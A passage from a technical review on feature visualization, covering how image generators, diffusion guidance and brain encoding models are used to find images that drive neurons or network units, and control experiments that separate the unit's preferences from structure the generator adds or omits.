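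Finally, a search can end at a local peak, an image that no small change improves even though a very different image would activate the unit more. Xiao and Kreiman looked for such peaks by blending the codes from two runs on the same unit. In CaffeNet's later layers, the halfway image activated the unit less than either endpoint, so the two runs had probably reached separate peaks. Real neurons may have many such peaks. Wang and Ponce (2026) describe a neuron that can respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, and a single run might find an image related to only one of these. Repeating the search from new random codes can reveal others, but only if the generator can produce them. This is one reason to search the same neuron with a second generator, such as BigGAN.

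## Optimizing images through a predictive model of the brain

Researchers can also separate the recording from the search. They first record responses to a large set of photographs and fit an encoding model, a network that predicts the response to any image. The search then runs through this model, and the animal or person sees only the finished images. A complete study has five steps:

1. Show many photographs and record the responses.
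2. Fit an encoding model $f$, so that $f(x)$ predicts the response to an image $x$.
3. Test the model on photographs left out of the fitting.
4. Search for an image with a high $f(x)$, with or without a generator.
5. Show the image to the animal or person and measure the real response.

The encoding model replaces the target network, so backpropagation works again and the search can try any number of images. This is especially useful with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The signal takes several seconds to rise and fall, so a live search with thousands of images would be very slow. Many studies stop after step 4, because step 5 requires another round of recording. Their images show what activates the model, which may differ from what activates the brain.

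### Energy-guided diffusion

*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) uses existing recordings from 1,244 neurons in macaque V4 and two encoding models. Each model has a core that computes image features for all the neurons, and a readout that turns these features into a predicted response for each neuron.

The Gaussian model's core is part of an adversarially robust ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs. Its readout takes features from one fixed position per neuron. The Attention model's core is a four-layer network trained only on the recordings. Its readout can take features from different positions in different images, because receptive fields in V4 can shift. For new images, the Attention model's predictions correlated about 12% better with the neurons' responses than the Gaussian model's did.

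The generator is a pixel diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which the researchers used without any retraining. As in guidance for a classifier's unit, each denoising step begins with the one-step estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0$. The rest of the step goes as follows:

1. Shrink $\hat{x}_0$ to 100 by 100 pixels and convert it to grey, the format that the encoding models take.
2. Run it through the encoding model to get the neuron's predicted response $f(\hat{x}_0)$.
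3. Compute the gradient of the energy $E = -f(\hat{x}_0)$ with respect to the noisy image $x_t$, and rescale it to a length of 1.
4. Add $\lambda$ times this gradient to the predicted noise, and remove noise as usual.

The changed noise prediction is

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \lambda\, \frac{\nabla_{x_t} E}{\lVert \nabla_{x_t} E \rVert}.$$

An energy is a number that the search minimizes. (The paper writes the energy as $f$ rather than $-f$, but minimizing $f$ would weaken the response.) The energy doesn't have to be based on a probability, so the same method can search for an image that strongly activates one neuron or one that reproduces the responses of many.

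Because of the rescaling, $\lambda$ alone sets the size of each push. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 10 for the Gaussian model and 5 for the Attention model. Typical noise for an image with 196,608 values has a length of about 443, so a push of 10 changes the noise by about 2%, but the pushes add up over 50 or 100 steps. A larger $\lambda$ raises the predicted response and makes the image less natural.

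### Scoring an image with a different model

The comparison method was gradient ascent on the pixels, with a blurred gradient and 1,000 steps. Both methods made images for 90 neurons that both encoding models predicted fairly well. The researchers gave all the images the same overall magnitude, so neither method could gain an advantage by raising the contrast. They kept the best of three runs.

They then scored each image with models that had not been used to make it. Some had the same architecture but came from a separate training run, and others had the other architecture. The table shows the average predicted responses.

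| Model used to make the image | Model used to score it | Pixel gradient ascent | Energy-guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian, trained separately | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Attention, trained separately | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the other three differences are. The diffusion images scored 19% and 24% higher than the pixel images on a model of the other architecture. Pixel search can exploit quirks of one model, and a different architecture is less likely to share them.

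Much of the predicted response still depended on the model used in the search. The Gaussian models predicted an average response of 11.76 to diffusion images made with their own architecture, but only 5.50 to those made with the Attention model. Both architectures learned from the same recordings, so they may share errors that this check can't detect. The check also can't detect structure added by the diffusion model. If a neuron responds to a curve and the diffusion model surrounds the curve with fur, both encoding models receive the curve and the fur together, and the predicted response can stay high.

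Energy-guided diffusion took 46 seconds per image, compared with 219 for pixel ascent. Faster generation helps in experiments that return to the same neurons, because the neurons' preferences can drift.

The paper includes responses from living neurons, but none to its diffusion images. The responses come from an earlier study that showed monkeys 48 images made by pixel ascent through the Gaussian model, along with seven control photographs. The Attention model predicted these responses better than the Gaussian model did, which is good evidence for the Attention model, especially since the 48 images were made using its competitor. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expect their diffusion images to activate real neurons at least as well as pixel images do, but they tested this only with models.

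### BrainDiVE

*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Henderson et al., 2023) applied the same idea to the human brain. Its method, BrainDiVE, searches for images that activate a whole group of voxels. The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a set of fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. The main analysis used four participants, each of whom had seen 10,000 photographs three times.

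For each participant, Luo and colleagues fitted an encoding model to about 9,000 of the photographs and tested it on the rest. The model takes CLIP's summary of an image, rescales it to length 1 and predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of its entries. The guidance objective is the average predicted response of the chosen voxels. Stable Diffusion ran with an empty prompt, so no written category influenced the image.

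BrainDiVE gives the encoding model a mixture of the clean estimate and the current noisy image:

$$x_t' = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \hat{x}_0 + \bigl(1 - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\bigr)\, x_t.$$

With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the estimate has a weight of 0.87. Near the end, when little noise is left, the current image has most of the weight. Stable Diffusion's decoder turns the mixture into pixels before the encoding model processes it.

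The first check used regions with known preferences for faces, places, bodies, words or food. A second CLIP-type model sorted the images into these five categories. For two participants, 77.0% and 78.8% of the top 100 synthesized images matched the region's preferred category, compared with 53.0% and 63.6% of the 100 photographs that had activated the region most in the scanner.

This shows that the synthesized images depict the expected categories clearly. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because the encoding model, the generator and the judge were all trained on similar collections of captioned web images. The forced choice among five categories also puts everyday photographs at a disadvantage, since a single photograph may contain a face, a meal and a room.

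### Differences within regions

Luo and colleagues then compared two regions that both respond to faces, the occipital face area (OFA) and the fusiform face area (FFA). Human raters saw groups of images for the two regions and judged which group had more of a given property. They found more photorealistic faces in the FFA images, and more animals and abstract shapes in the OFA images.

Some of these differences were larger in the synthesized images. For one participant's most activating photographs, raters chose the OFA group as more abstract in 24% of comparisons and the FFA group in 21%. For the synthesized images, the figures were 80% and 6%. BrainDiVE may have isolated a real preference that cluttered photographs had hidden. But searching for the strongest response can also turn a small difference between two sets of model weights into a large visible one, and the raters' judgments don't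 show which explanation is correct.

The method also suggested divisions within regions. Luo and colleagues grouped voxels by their weights in the encoding model and synthesized images for each group. In the food region, one group's images showed mostly bread-like foods, and the other's showed more colourful foods and more fruit and vegetables. In the occipital place area (OPA), which responds to scenes, one group's images showed indoor scenes and the other's showed distant outdoor views.

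Real photographs support the OPA result more strongly than the OFA result. Among the photographs that had activated the voxels most, raters chose those for the first OPA group as more indoor in 71% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the participant. The generator did not influence those photographs. But the groups came from an encoding model fitted to many of the same responses, so a test with new recordings was still necessary.

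### Showing the images to people

Luo and colleagues had left that test to future work. Henderson, Luo and colleagues then showed BrainDiVE images to 12 new participants in an fMRI scanner. They reported first results in *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex* (2025), and a fuller account followed in *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (2026). The images activated their target regions, which showed stronger category preferences than with natural images. Different images also activated OFA and FFA to different degrees, and OPA showed a gradual change from back to front that the researchers link to distance and to indoor versus outdoor scenes.

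These results are much stronger evidence than the CLIP check. The participants had not supplied data for the encoding models, so the images must have captured preferences that people share. But the images also exaggerated certain simple and intermediate image statistics. According to the 2026 study, this suggests that the regions respond to continuous features as well as to categories. The exaggeration also makes the images harder to interpret, since a viewer may see a face while part of the response comes from contrast or curvature.

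This kind of control is possible without a generator. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* describes an encoding model built on Inception V3 and fitted to brain responses to films. The researchers optimized images by gradient ascent with handwritten priors, then showed them to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of five regions responded more to images optimized for them than to images optimized for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and only in FFA for the other.

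The researchers then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The targeted response was significantly higher in three of the five regions, including FFA. The experiments are small, and no participant saw BrainDiVE images for comparison. Still, the results show that a region can respond to images even when no generator has made them look like photographs.

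### TRIBE v2 without a generator

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) leaves out the generator because a face in the image might come from the generator rather than the encoding model. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* gives a similar reason for searching without naturalistic constraints.

TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses across the cortex from the features of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent's method has several handwritten priors, although they call it prior-free. It builds a grey image from a limited set of waves and penalizes strong waves. The objective also subtracts the average predicted response in the rest of the cortex, because otherwise the images tended to activate many regions at once.

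For FFA, all five runs produced eyes, noses or other parts of faces. The runs used no image generator, so these features must come from the encoding model itself. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five FFA images in their figure with the clearest face they had ever obtained, so the best example calls for some caution.

The results for places differ more from BrainDiVE's. For the parahippocampal place area (PPA), a region that responds to scenes, every run produced parallel straight lines that did not obviously look like a scene. BrainDiVE's top 100 images for place voxels showed places 97% and 100% of the time. Perhaps straight lines raise the predicted response and Stable Diffusion turns them into rooms and buildings. But the two studies also used different encoding models and slightly different regions, which may explain the difference instead. Running both searches through the same encoding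 model would show whether the generator is responsible.

TRIBE v2 predicted an FFA response of 0.339 to the synthesized image, about four times the 0.080 it predicted for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent describe the image as an adversarial super-stimulus. They compared it with only one photograph, and no one has measured a brain's response to it, so the high value may be partly due to model error.

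The images for MT, a region that responds to motion, contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. A still image can't show whether the model distinguishes real movement from streaks that only suggest it. *NEvo* (2026) uses an encoding model to synthesize video rather than still images, which would allow a more direct test.

### Errors in the model and errors in the generator

Suppose an encoding model predicts that a neuron will fire 40 spikes per second in response to a synthesized picture of a face under a hat. If the neuron fires at only 10, the model was wrong about this image. If it fires at 40, the prediction was right, but the hat may still be irrelevant to the neuron's response, like the grass under the lawn mower.

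| Test | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Record real responses to the finished image | The encoding model predicts the wrong response |
| Score the image with a different architecture | The image exploits a quirk of one encoding model |
| Repeat the search with another generator and the same encoding model | The content depends on the generator |
| Change one part of the image and record again | The generator added content that the neuron doesn't need |

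Errors in the encoding model are a serious concern with synthetic images. In a talk listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), Ruolin Wang and colleagues reported tests of 126 encoding models for FFA, PPA and a region that responds to bodies. The models did not predict responses to synthetic images or video. The BrainDiVE images still activated their target regions in the scanner. This is possible because a model can be used to find images that activate a region strongly even if it can't predict how responses differ from one synthetic image to the next.

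*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026) reports that encoding models perform worse the further the test images are from their training data. This is a reason to use a realistic generator, even though it tends to add surroundings, because it keeps the search near the photographs the model was trained on.

Several recent studies edit images or generate new ones but measure only predicted responses. Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, identified the parts of a photograph that an encoding model relied on for each voxel and described them in words. When an image editor added or removed these features, the predicted response changed in the expected direction. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) turns a written hypothesis about a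 monkey neuron into new images, then ranks their predicted responses among those to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Images without the hypothesized content ranked near the middle, even though they went through the same search over positions and sizes, so the content must have raised the predictions.

These tests can show that a feature matters to the encoding model. If the model has wrongly learned that a neuron responds to hats, removing the hat from a picture will lower the predicted response and seem to confirm the mistake. Recording the neuron's responses to the picture with and without the hat would reveal the mistake.

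## How a generator can add structure or leave it out

The hat above the face and the grass under the lawn mower are examples of added structure, which is content that the generator supplied but the unit does not need. The opposite error, missing structure, occurs when the generator cannot produce something that the unit responds to. Both errors result from how the search works and can occur even when it finds the best available image.

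The argument for added structure has three premises:

1. The search can return only images that the generator can produce.
2. In those images, some features always appear together.
3. The unit may respond to only one of these features.

If all three premises hold, the image that most activates the unit can contain a feature that has no effect on the unit. The first premise is true by construction. The second depends on the generator, and is more plausible for BigGAN's complete objects than for DeePSim's loose textures. The third depends on the unit, and is what the researcher is trying to find out.

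### A mower that always comes with grass

Suppose an image has only two features, the amount of mower $x_1$ and the amount of grass $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The unit responds only to the mower, so $a = x_1$. The generator's code is a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, and the generator draws

$$G(z) = (z,\; 0.9z).$$

The activation on the generator's images is $z$. The search raises $z$ to 1 and returns the image $(1, 0.9)$, a mower on a lawn. If we erase the grass, the image becomes $(1, 0)$ and the activation is still 1.

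The gradient of the activation is 1 for the mower and 0 for the grass, so a search over the features themselves would not change the grass. Searching through the generator multiplies this gradient by $J J^{\top}$, where $J$ is now the column $(1, 0.9)$. The resulting step is $\epsilon\,(1, 0.9)$, which adds nine units of grass for every ten of mower.

Other units would have led to the same picture:

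| Unit | Activation for the best image, (1, 0.9) | Activation after erasing the grass |
|---|---|---|
| $a = x_1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $a = x_1 + x_2$ | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| $a = x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| $a = x_1 - x_2$ | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The last unit is the most troubling case. Grass suppresses it, yet the generated image that activates it most shows a mower on a lawn, because the generator does not produce mowers without lawns. The structure a generator adds can therefore include content that suppresses the unit.

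### A selective unit that seems unresponsive

Now suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two neighbouring areas. The unit $a = x_1 - x_2$ is a simple edge detector, which responds when the first area is bright and the second is dark. If the generator can draw only $(z, z)$, both areas are always equally bright, and

$$a(G(z)) = z - z = 0$$

for every code. The gradient with respect to $z$ is also zero, so gradient ascent never moves. A genetic algorithm would do no better, since every image gets the same score. A researcher might conclude that the unit is dead, although it would respond at full strength to the edge $(1, 0)$.

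Real generators are rarely this limited, but they can fail in a similar way. Wang and Ponce found that searches in V1 with BigGAN failed in all ten sessions, while searches with DeePSim succeeded in all ten, so the neurons were clearly responsive. A search may fail even when the generator can produce the right image, because that image may be hard to reach. *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, the Kempner Institute's account of the same study, compares a poorly matched latent space to a treacherous landscape.

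Missing structure is harder to notice when the search partly succeeds. With the earlier generator, $(z, 0.9z)$, the search produces a picture that gives the edge detector an activation of 0.1. The picture doesn't show that the unit could have reached 1, so a viewer may think the unit is weakly selective and prefers two bright areas.

### Can the two contributions be separated?

Fel and colleagues call it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's, though later in the paper they call it only difficult. It is impossible from a single image, but further experiments can help researchers separate the two.

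The four units in the table all produce the image $(1, 0.9)$, so we cannot tell from the image alone which one we are studying. Reporting the activation doesn't solve the problem, since a value of 1.9 could come from $a = x_1 + x_2$ or from $a = 1.9x_1$, which ignores the grass. More searches with the same generator don't help either, because every image they return has the same ratio of grass to mower.

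A single image still shows that its content as a whole is enough to activate the unit to the measured level. The objection applies only to features that the generator cannot separate. If the generator can draw a mower with or without grass, and grass appears whatever the starting code, the grass probably raises the activation. That inference requires knowing what the generator can draw, which the image doesn't show.

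Measuring a unit's activation for two images outside the generator's range, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, distinguishes all four units. Researchers can nearly always make such measurements, because a search already requires them to record the unit's response to new images. They can collect this evidence through control experiments and comparisons between generators.

Testing features one at a time can still miss content that matters. Suppose the unit takes whichever feature is stronger, $a = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and the image has a mower at $x_1 = 1$ and grass at $x_2 = 0.9$. Erasing the grass leaves the activation at 1, and erasing the mower instead lowers it only to 0.9. Each feature seems almost irrelevant, yet erasing both brings the activation to 0. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten features have 1,024 combinations. The separation is possible in principle, but researchers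 will usually achieve it only for the features they thought to test.

### Typical content and required content

A defender of generators could reply that a picture of what usually activates a lawn mower unit should include grass, because most photographs that activate the unit show it. On this view, the aim is to sample from $p(x \mid \text{unit active})$, the distribution of natural images that activate the unit.

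Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this reply a precise form. They look for a distribution of images $q$ whose average activation is at least some chosen level, and which otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over images drawn from $q$. The solution is

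$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ depends on the chosen level. Each natural image keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. If $a$ is the logarithm of a class probability and $\beta = 1$, this is the distribution that PPGN was meant to sample.

Suppose that nine in ten photographs of lawn mowers include grass, and that a unit's activation is 1 for any mower and 0 for anything else. The formula multiplies the probability of every mower photograph by the same factor, $e^\beta$, with or without grass, so 90% of the mower images in $q$ still include grass. A perfect sampler would therefore show grass in nine out of ten mower images, even though grass has no effect on the unit's activation.

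The grass is typical content, meaning it is common in natural images that activate the unit. The mower is required content, because the activation falls without it. Viewers can easily mistake the typical content in a set of samples for required content. Ten mower images drawn from this distribution have about a 35% chance of all including grass.

Sampling has an advantage over a search that returns one best image. It should eventually produce a mower on concrete, and if that image activates the unit just as strongly, grass cannot be required. In this example, 22 mower images would give a 90% chance of seeing at least one without grass. But sampling more images will not help if the generator cannot produce a mower without grass.

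The two answers can also differ in the opposite direction. The required content may be something that natural images never show by itself, such as a flat patch of white next to yellow. Samples from $p(x \mid \text{unit active})$ would then show cockatoos and daisies, but never the bare patch. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior on natural images can miss unnatural content that matters for the network. Fel and colleagues write of their own method that an informative image may have to depart from the statistics of natural images.

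Zhou and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that their images produce a high average activation. A set of images of mowers on lawns meets that standard whether or not the unit responds to grass. Their experiments used features from DINOv3, a vision network, and a sampler that guides a diffusion model with a feature's activation. In a blinded comparison covering 100 features, four people rated how clearly each set of four images shared a meaning, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for the generator-free method of Fel and colleagues and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. These ratings are good evidence that the images are easier to interpret, but they do not show that the interpretations are correct, because a lawn in all four images would also make their shared meaning clearer.

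In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both one feature's activation and a score for how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. Across four images, the text score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed considerably, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They use this result to argue against adding a second objective. It also shows that very different images can activate a feature about equally, so something other than the feature must determine which of them a search returns. Without a text prompt, the generator's prior can determine this.

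Which answer a researcher needs depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Answer needed |
|---|---|
| Predict which photographs in a collection will activate a unit | Typical content |
| Find out whether a classifier relies on the background | Required content |
| Predict the response to an unusual scene, such as a mower in a shop window | Required content |
| Tell apart two units that respond to similar photographs | Required content, since their typical content may be the same |
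| Activate a neuron strongly in an experiment | Neither, if the recorded response confirms that the image works |

Typical content also depends on which photographs count as natural. A generator trained on garden photographs produces misleading images for a camera in a warehouse full of lawn mowers. Required content is a property of the unit, so it would be the same in the garden and the warehouse.

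### Searches without a generator

Searching over pixels avoids the generator, but a handwritten penalty is also a prior, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the resulting image mixes the unit's preference with the penalty's effect. Fel and colleagues, by contrast, describe images made with handwritten penalties or random shifts as faithful, on the grounds that they depend only on the network under study.

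The two-feature examples show that a penalty can produce both errors. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ again be the brightness of neighbouring areas, and let the search change them freely while a penalty favors smooth images. For the unit $a = x_1$, it maximizes

$$x_1 - 5\,(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The best image is $(1, 1)$. The second area is bright only because a dark one would incur a penalty, so the penalty adds structure without a generator. For the edge detector, the objective is $(x_1 - x_2) - 5\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is highest when the two areas differ by only 0.1. The edge nearly disappears, and the activation is 0.1 instead of a possible 1. The penalty and the generator $(z, 0.9z)$ produce nearly the same pictures here, so agreement between a generator-based search and a pixel search doesn't prove that the content comes from the unit.

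Removing every penalty would solve the problem in this example, because the search would then leave irrelevant areas unchanged, but in a real network it brings back the noise. Even without penalties, the researcher has to choose how the search moves. The direction of steepest ascent depends on how we measure the distance between two images, and *Feature Visualization* shows that different measures give very different directions for the same objective. The search behind its images adjusts the strengths of wave patterns, rescaled so that coarse and fine patterns have equal energy. This rescaling can change which peak the search reaches, but not which images are peaks. According to the article, it is unclear whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior.

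*Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from weak priors to learned priors and real photographs. Searches with weak priors avoid misleading correlations but are less connected to how the network works in real use. Learned priors and photographs stay closer to real use but can introduce those correlations. Measurements by Fel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in their own method, which uses no generator. Removing its random crops and noise raised the average output of the class units from 5.05 to 11.7 but made the images less like real photographs of the class.

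*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that an image made without a generator can be unrelated to what a unit responds to in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from a visualization search. Its output copies a unit that responds to feathers if the input is a photograph, and one that responds to donuts if it is a visualization. Searching for the image that most activates the output therefore produces a donut, even though the output responds to feathers and not donuts in photographs. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

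They also fooled the method without using a detector. In a ResNet-50, they added filters that stay at zero for natural images and become active only when a unit's activation is unusually high. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. A generator would prevent this only if it kept activations within the range that photographs produce, and XDream's images often produce activations above that range.

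Geirhos and colleagues built these networks to deceive, so the networks show only that such failures are possible. Their results for unmodified networks are more worrying in practice. They compared which units respond to visualizations and to natural images, and found that the two kinds of image largely follow different paths through the network. A pixel search can therefore find an image that activates the unit through a combination of earlier units that photographs seldom activate. The Brendel Group's *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* likewise reports that images from the widely used generator-free method convey less causal understanding than researchers had thought. A researcher who works without a generator still has to test which parts of the image matter, and whether they also matter in photographs.

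## Control experiments on a single generator

A researcher can check a generator's influence without switching to a different one. Before the search, they can train the target network on unusual photographs and see whether the generated images change to match. After the search, they can edit part of a finished image and measure the activation again.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

In their 2016 paper on DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of the coherent shape, natural colour and sharp texture in their images came from the generator. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half were ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered ImageNet photographs. For one network, they cut each of these photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters. For another, they reordered the colour channels from red-green-blue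 to blue-red-green. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

They then ran DGN-AM on both halves of each network, with the generator unchanged. Units trained on ordinary photographs often produced sharp, coherent objects in realistic colours. Units trained on altered photographs produced objects that were cut up, wrongly coloured, or lacking fine detail.

The comparison is strong because both groups of units belong to the same network and share a generator. The generator was trained to reconstruct ordinary photographs, yet it produced cut-up objects for the units trained on cut-up objects, so it doesn't make every image look like a whole, natural object.

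However, the training made this test easier than ordinary use. These networks treat ordinary and shuffled robins as different classes, so the unit for ordinary robins has to respond more to a whole bird than to a cut-up one. A standard CaffeNet's training doesn't require this difference. If its robin unit responds equally to both, the generator's biases determine which one appears, probably a whole robin. The experiment therefore shows only that DGN-AM can reveal a unit's preference for a particular arrangement when the unit has one, although Nguyen and colleagues cite it as evidence that the global structure in their standard CaffeNet images does not come from the generator. Measuring the standard robin unit's response to whole and shuffled photographs of robins would test whether it has such a preference.

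The alterations also affect the whole picture, but added structure is often an object that accompanies another, such as the grass around a lawn mower. A shuffled photograph of a lawn mower still contains the grass, so this control cannot show whether the grass matters.

### Five classes split by pose

Many DGN-AM images are not canonical, meaning they don't show the whole object in a typical pose. A school bus may appear off to one side, and a dog may look like a blob of fur. Either the method failed, or these units were trained on photographs too varied to have one typical view.

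Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with non-canonical images and moved the canonical photographs from each into a new class. They used data augmentation, which makes varied copies of photographs, to bring each of the ten classes up to about 1,300 images. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The images for the new classes' units were canonical, including a complete school bus with wheels and windows and an Irish terrier standing on its feet. The images for the original five classes, which kept the remaining photographs, were much like the earlier ones.

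They also reported how common canonical photographs are in the original classes:

| Usual DGN-AM image | Share of canonical training photographs |
|---|---|
| Not canonical | School bus 2%, tabby cat 3%, Irish terrier 4%, hartebeest 6%, cup 18% |
| Often canonical | Joystick 19%, lipstick 29%, table lamp 31%, beacon 39%, brambling 49% |

The generator could evidently draw a complete school bus all along, so limits on what it can draw do not explain the earlier images. The shares are consistent with the units having learned from varied views, although cups and joysticks have almost the same share and fall on opposite sides.

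The school bus result is based on only about 26 photographs (2% of 1,300), so augmentation must have produced about 50 versions of each. The new unit may have learned those particular pictures rather than a general pose.

Nguyen and colleagues judged both controls by eye. The differences they describe are large, but a blind test would have measured them. For example, raters could have sorted unlabelled images into those from ordinary units and those from shuffled ones.

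Both controls also used only class units, because a researcher can choose the training photographs for a class but not what a hidden unit learns from them. The target networks all shared the architecture of the generator's encoder. DGN-AM's images were less clear for ResNet-50, so it could be hard to tell a cut-up object from a badly drawn one.

The results don't carry over to other generators. DeePSim can produce an unusually wide range of images, whereas BigGAN might produce a whole robin even for a unit trained on shuffled robins. A diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs may have a similar problem. Anyone using these generators would need to repeat the controls, and a whole robin for the unit trained on shuffled robins would be a clear case of missing structure.

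### Removing one element at a time

Retraining tests a method in general. To find out whether the grass in a particular image matters, a researcher can edit that image:

1. Measure the unit's activation for the finished image.
2. List the visible elements and outline each one, before measuring any edits.
3. Replace one element with something neutral, such as a blur or the average colour of its surroundings, and measure the activation again.
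4. Make edits of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and measure those too.
5. Repeat with a different filling, and remove elements in pairs in case the unit responds to either one.
6. Place any element that mattered on a plain background to see whether it activates the unit by itself.

Suppose that the search for a hidden unit produces a lawn mower on grass, and that the mower's housing has a curved edge. The numbers in this table are invented:

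| Version of the image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Full image | 10 |
| Grass removed | 9.8 |
| Curved edge removed | 1.5 |
| Twenty edits of the same size as the edge, elsewhere | 9.1 to 10.2, average 9.7 |
| Curved edge alone on grey | 8.4 |

Removing the grass from the picture lowers the unit's activation by 2%, while removing the curved edge lowers it by 85%, to about 2. Twenty edits of the same size elsewhere lower it by only 3% on average, so damage to the image can't explain the larger drop. The unit responds mainly to the curved edge, although the picture suggests that it detects lawn mowers.

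The grass covers so much of the picture that an edit of equal size elsewhere would have to cover the mower. The lack of this control matters less because editing the grass hardly changed the unit's activation. The grass in this image appears to be structure added by the generator, though the unit could still respond to grass in a picture without the curved edge.

Running the same test on a living neuron requires showing each version of the image repeatedly, because the neuron's spike count varies between presentations. If the full image evokes 10 spikes on average, single counts typically differ from that average by about 3. A few presentations would be enough to detect the drop to 1.5, but measuring the drop to 9.8 with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 2,000 presentations of each version.

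Removing the edge also removes any hidden pattern in the same place. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that a synthetic image can look meaningful and still influence a network through such patterns. Their method, SNAFUE, reduces this problem by replacing synthetic patches with natural ones. It searches for natural images that produce activations in the target network similar to those from the synthetic patches, pastes them into other photographs and keeps those that best fool the classifier. For the lawn mower, a researcher could paste in a similar edge from a real photograph. If the activation returns to nearly 10, the visible shape is probably responsible.

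### Side effects of editing

An edit that removes part of an image also puts something in its place. A grey rectangle has straight borders, which may activate a unit that responds to edges, and a smooth patch may suppress a unit that responds to texture.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, illustrates how hard such results can be to interpret. He applied classifiers' final layers separately at each position in the image, before and after covering the labelled object. A ResNet-50 predicted the object's class somewhere in the background in 34.5% of photographs before the object was covered and 28.7% afterwards. The remaining predictions could come from real clues in the background, or partly from the cover. For some classes, convolutional networks predicted the hidden object's class in the background more often after he covered it. The background pixels had not changed,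 so the increase must come from the cover or from the loss of something that had favored another class.

Using several fillings helps show whether a result depends on the edit. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a classifier relies on a named concept by hiding it in photographs. The study uses seven fillings, including blur, white, the average colour and a shift in hue. A separate vision-language model selects the filling that best removes the concept from each photograph. The classifier under study plays no part in this choice, so the researchers can't accidentally select the filling that produces the largest drop in its output.

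Tokas and colleagues recommend comparing the ranks of concepts instead of individual values, which is sensible because the size of a drop depends on the filling. They checked their results against reference values that also came from hiding parts of photographs, and acknowledge that this similarity might inflate the agreement. Both sets of values could contain the same side effects.

Filling the hole with a diffusion model makes the edit less obvious, but the new patch has its own peculiarities. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) lists hidden units in a ResNet50V2 whose activations fell in tests using Stable Diffusion. If a researcher fills part of a real photograph this way, some of the drop in a unit's activation may occur because the patch is synthetic. Redrawing patches of the same size elsewhere with the same model would help measure this effect.

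Image editors can also handle removal badly. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model tests hypotheses about classifiers by generating and editing images. They instruct the model to ask for things to be replaced rather than "removed". But replacing grass with concrete shows only the difference between a unit's responses to the two, and the unit may respond to concrete too. Testing sand, snow and bare floor as well would make the comparison more informative.

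Researchers can also edit the generator's settings instead of the pixels. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes Detect, which changes one StyleGAN feature at a time. Methods that change the whole code mix relevant features with irrelevant ones. Editing a single feature leaves no hole in the image, but it can only produce images that StyleGAN can generate. If no setting changes the grass without changing the mower, the researcher has to edit the pixels.

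### Planted triggers

Researchers can find structure that the generator added by removing elements from its images, but this test can't detect structure that the generator failed to draw. To look for missing structure, they can plant a known feature in a network and check whether the generated images show it.

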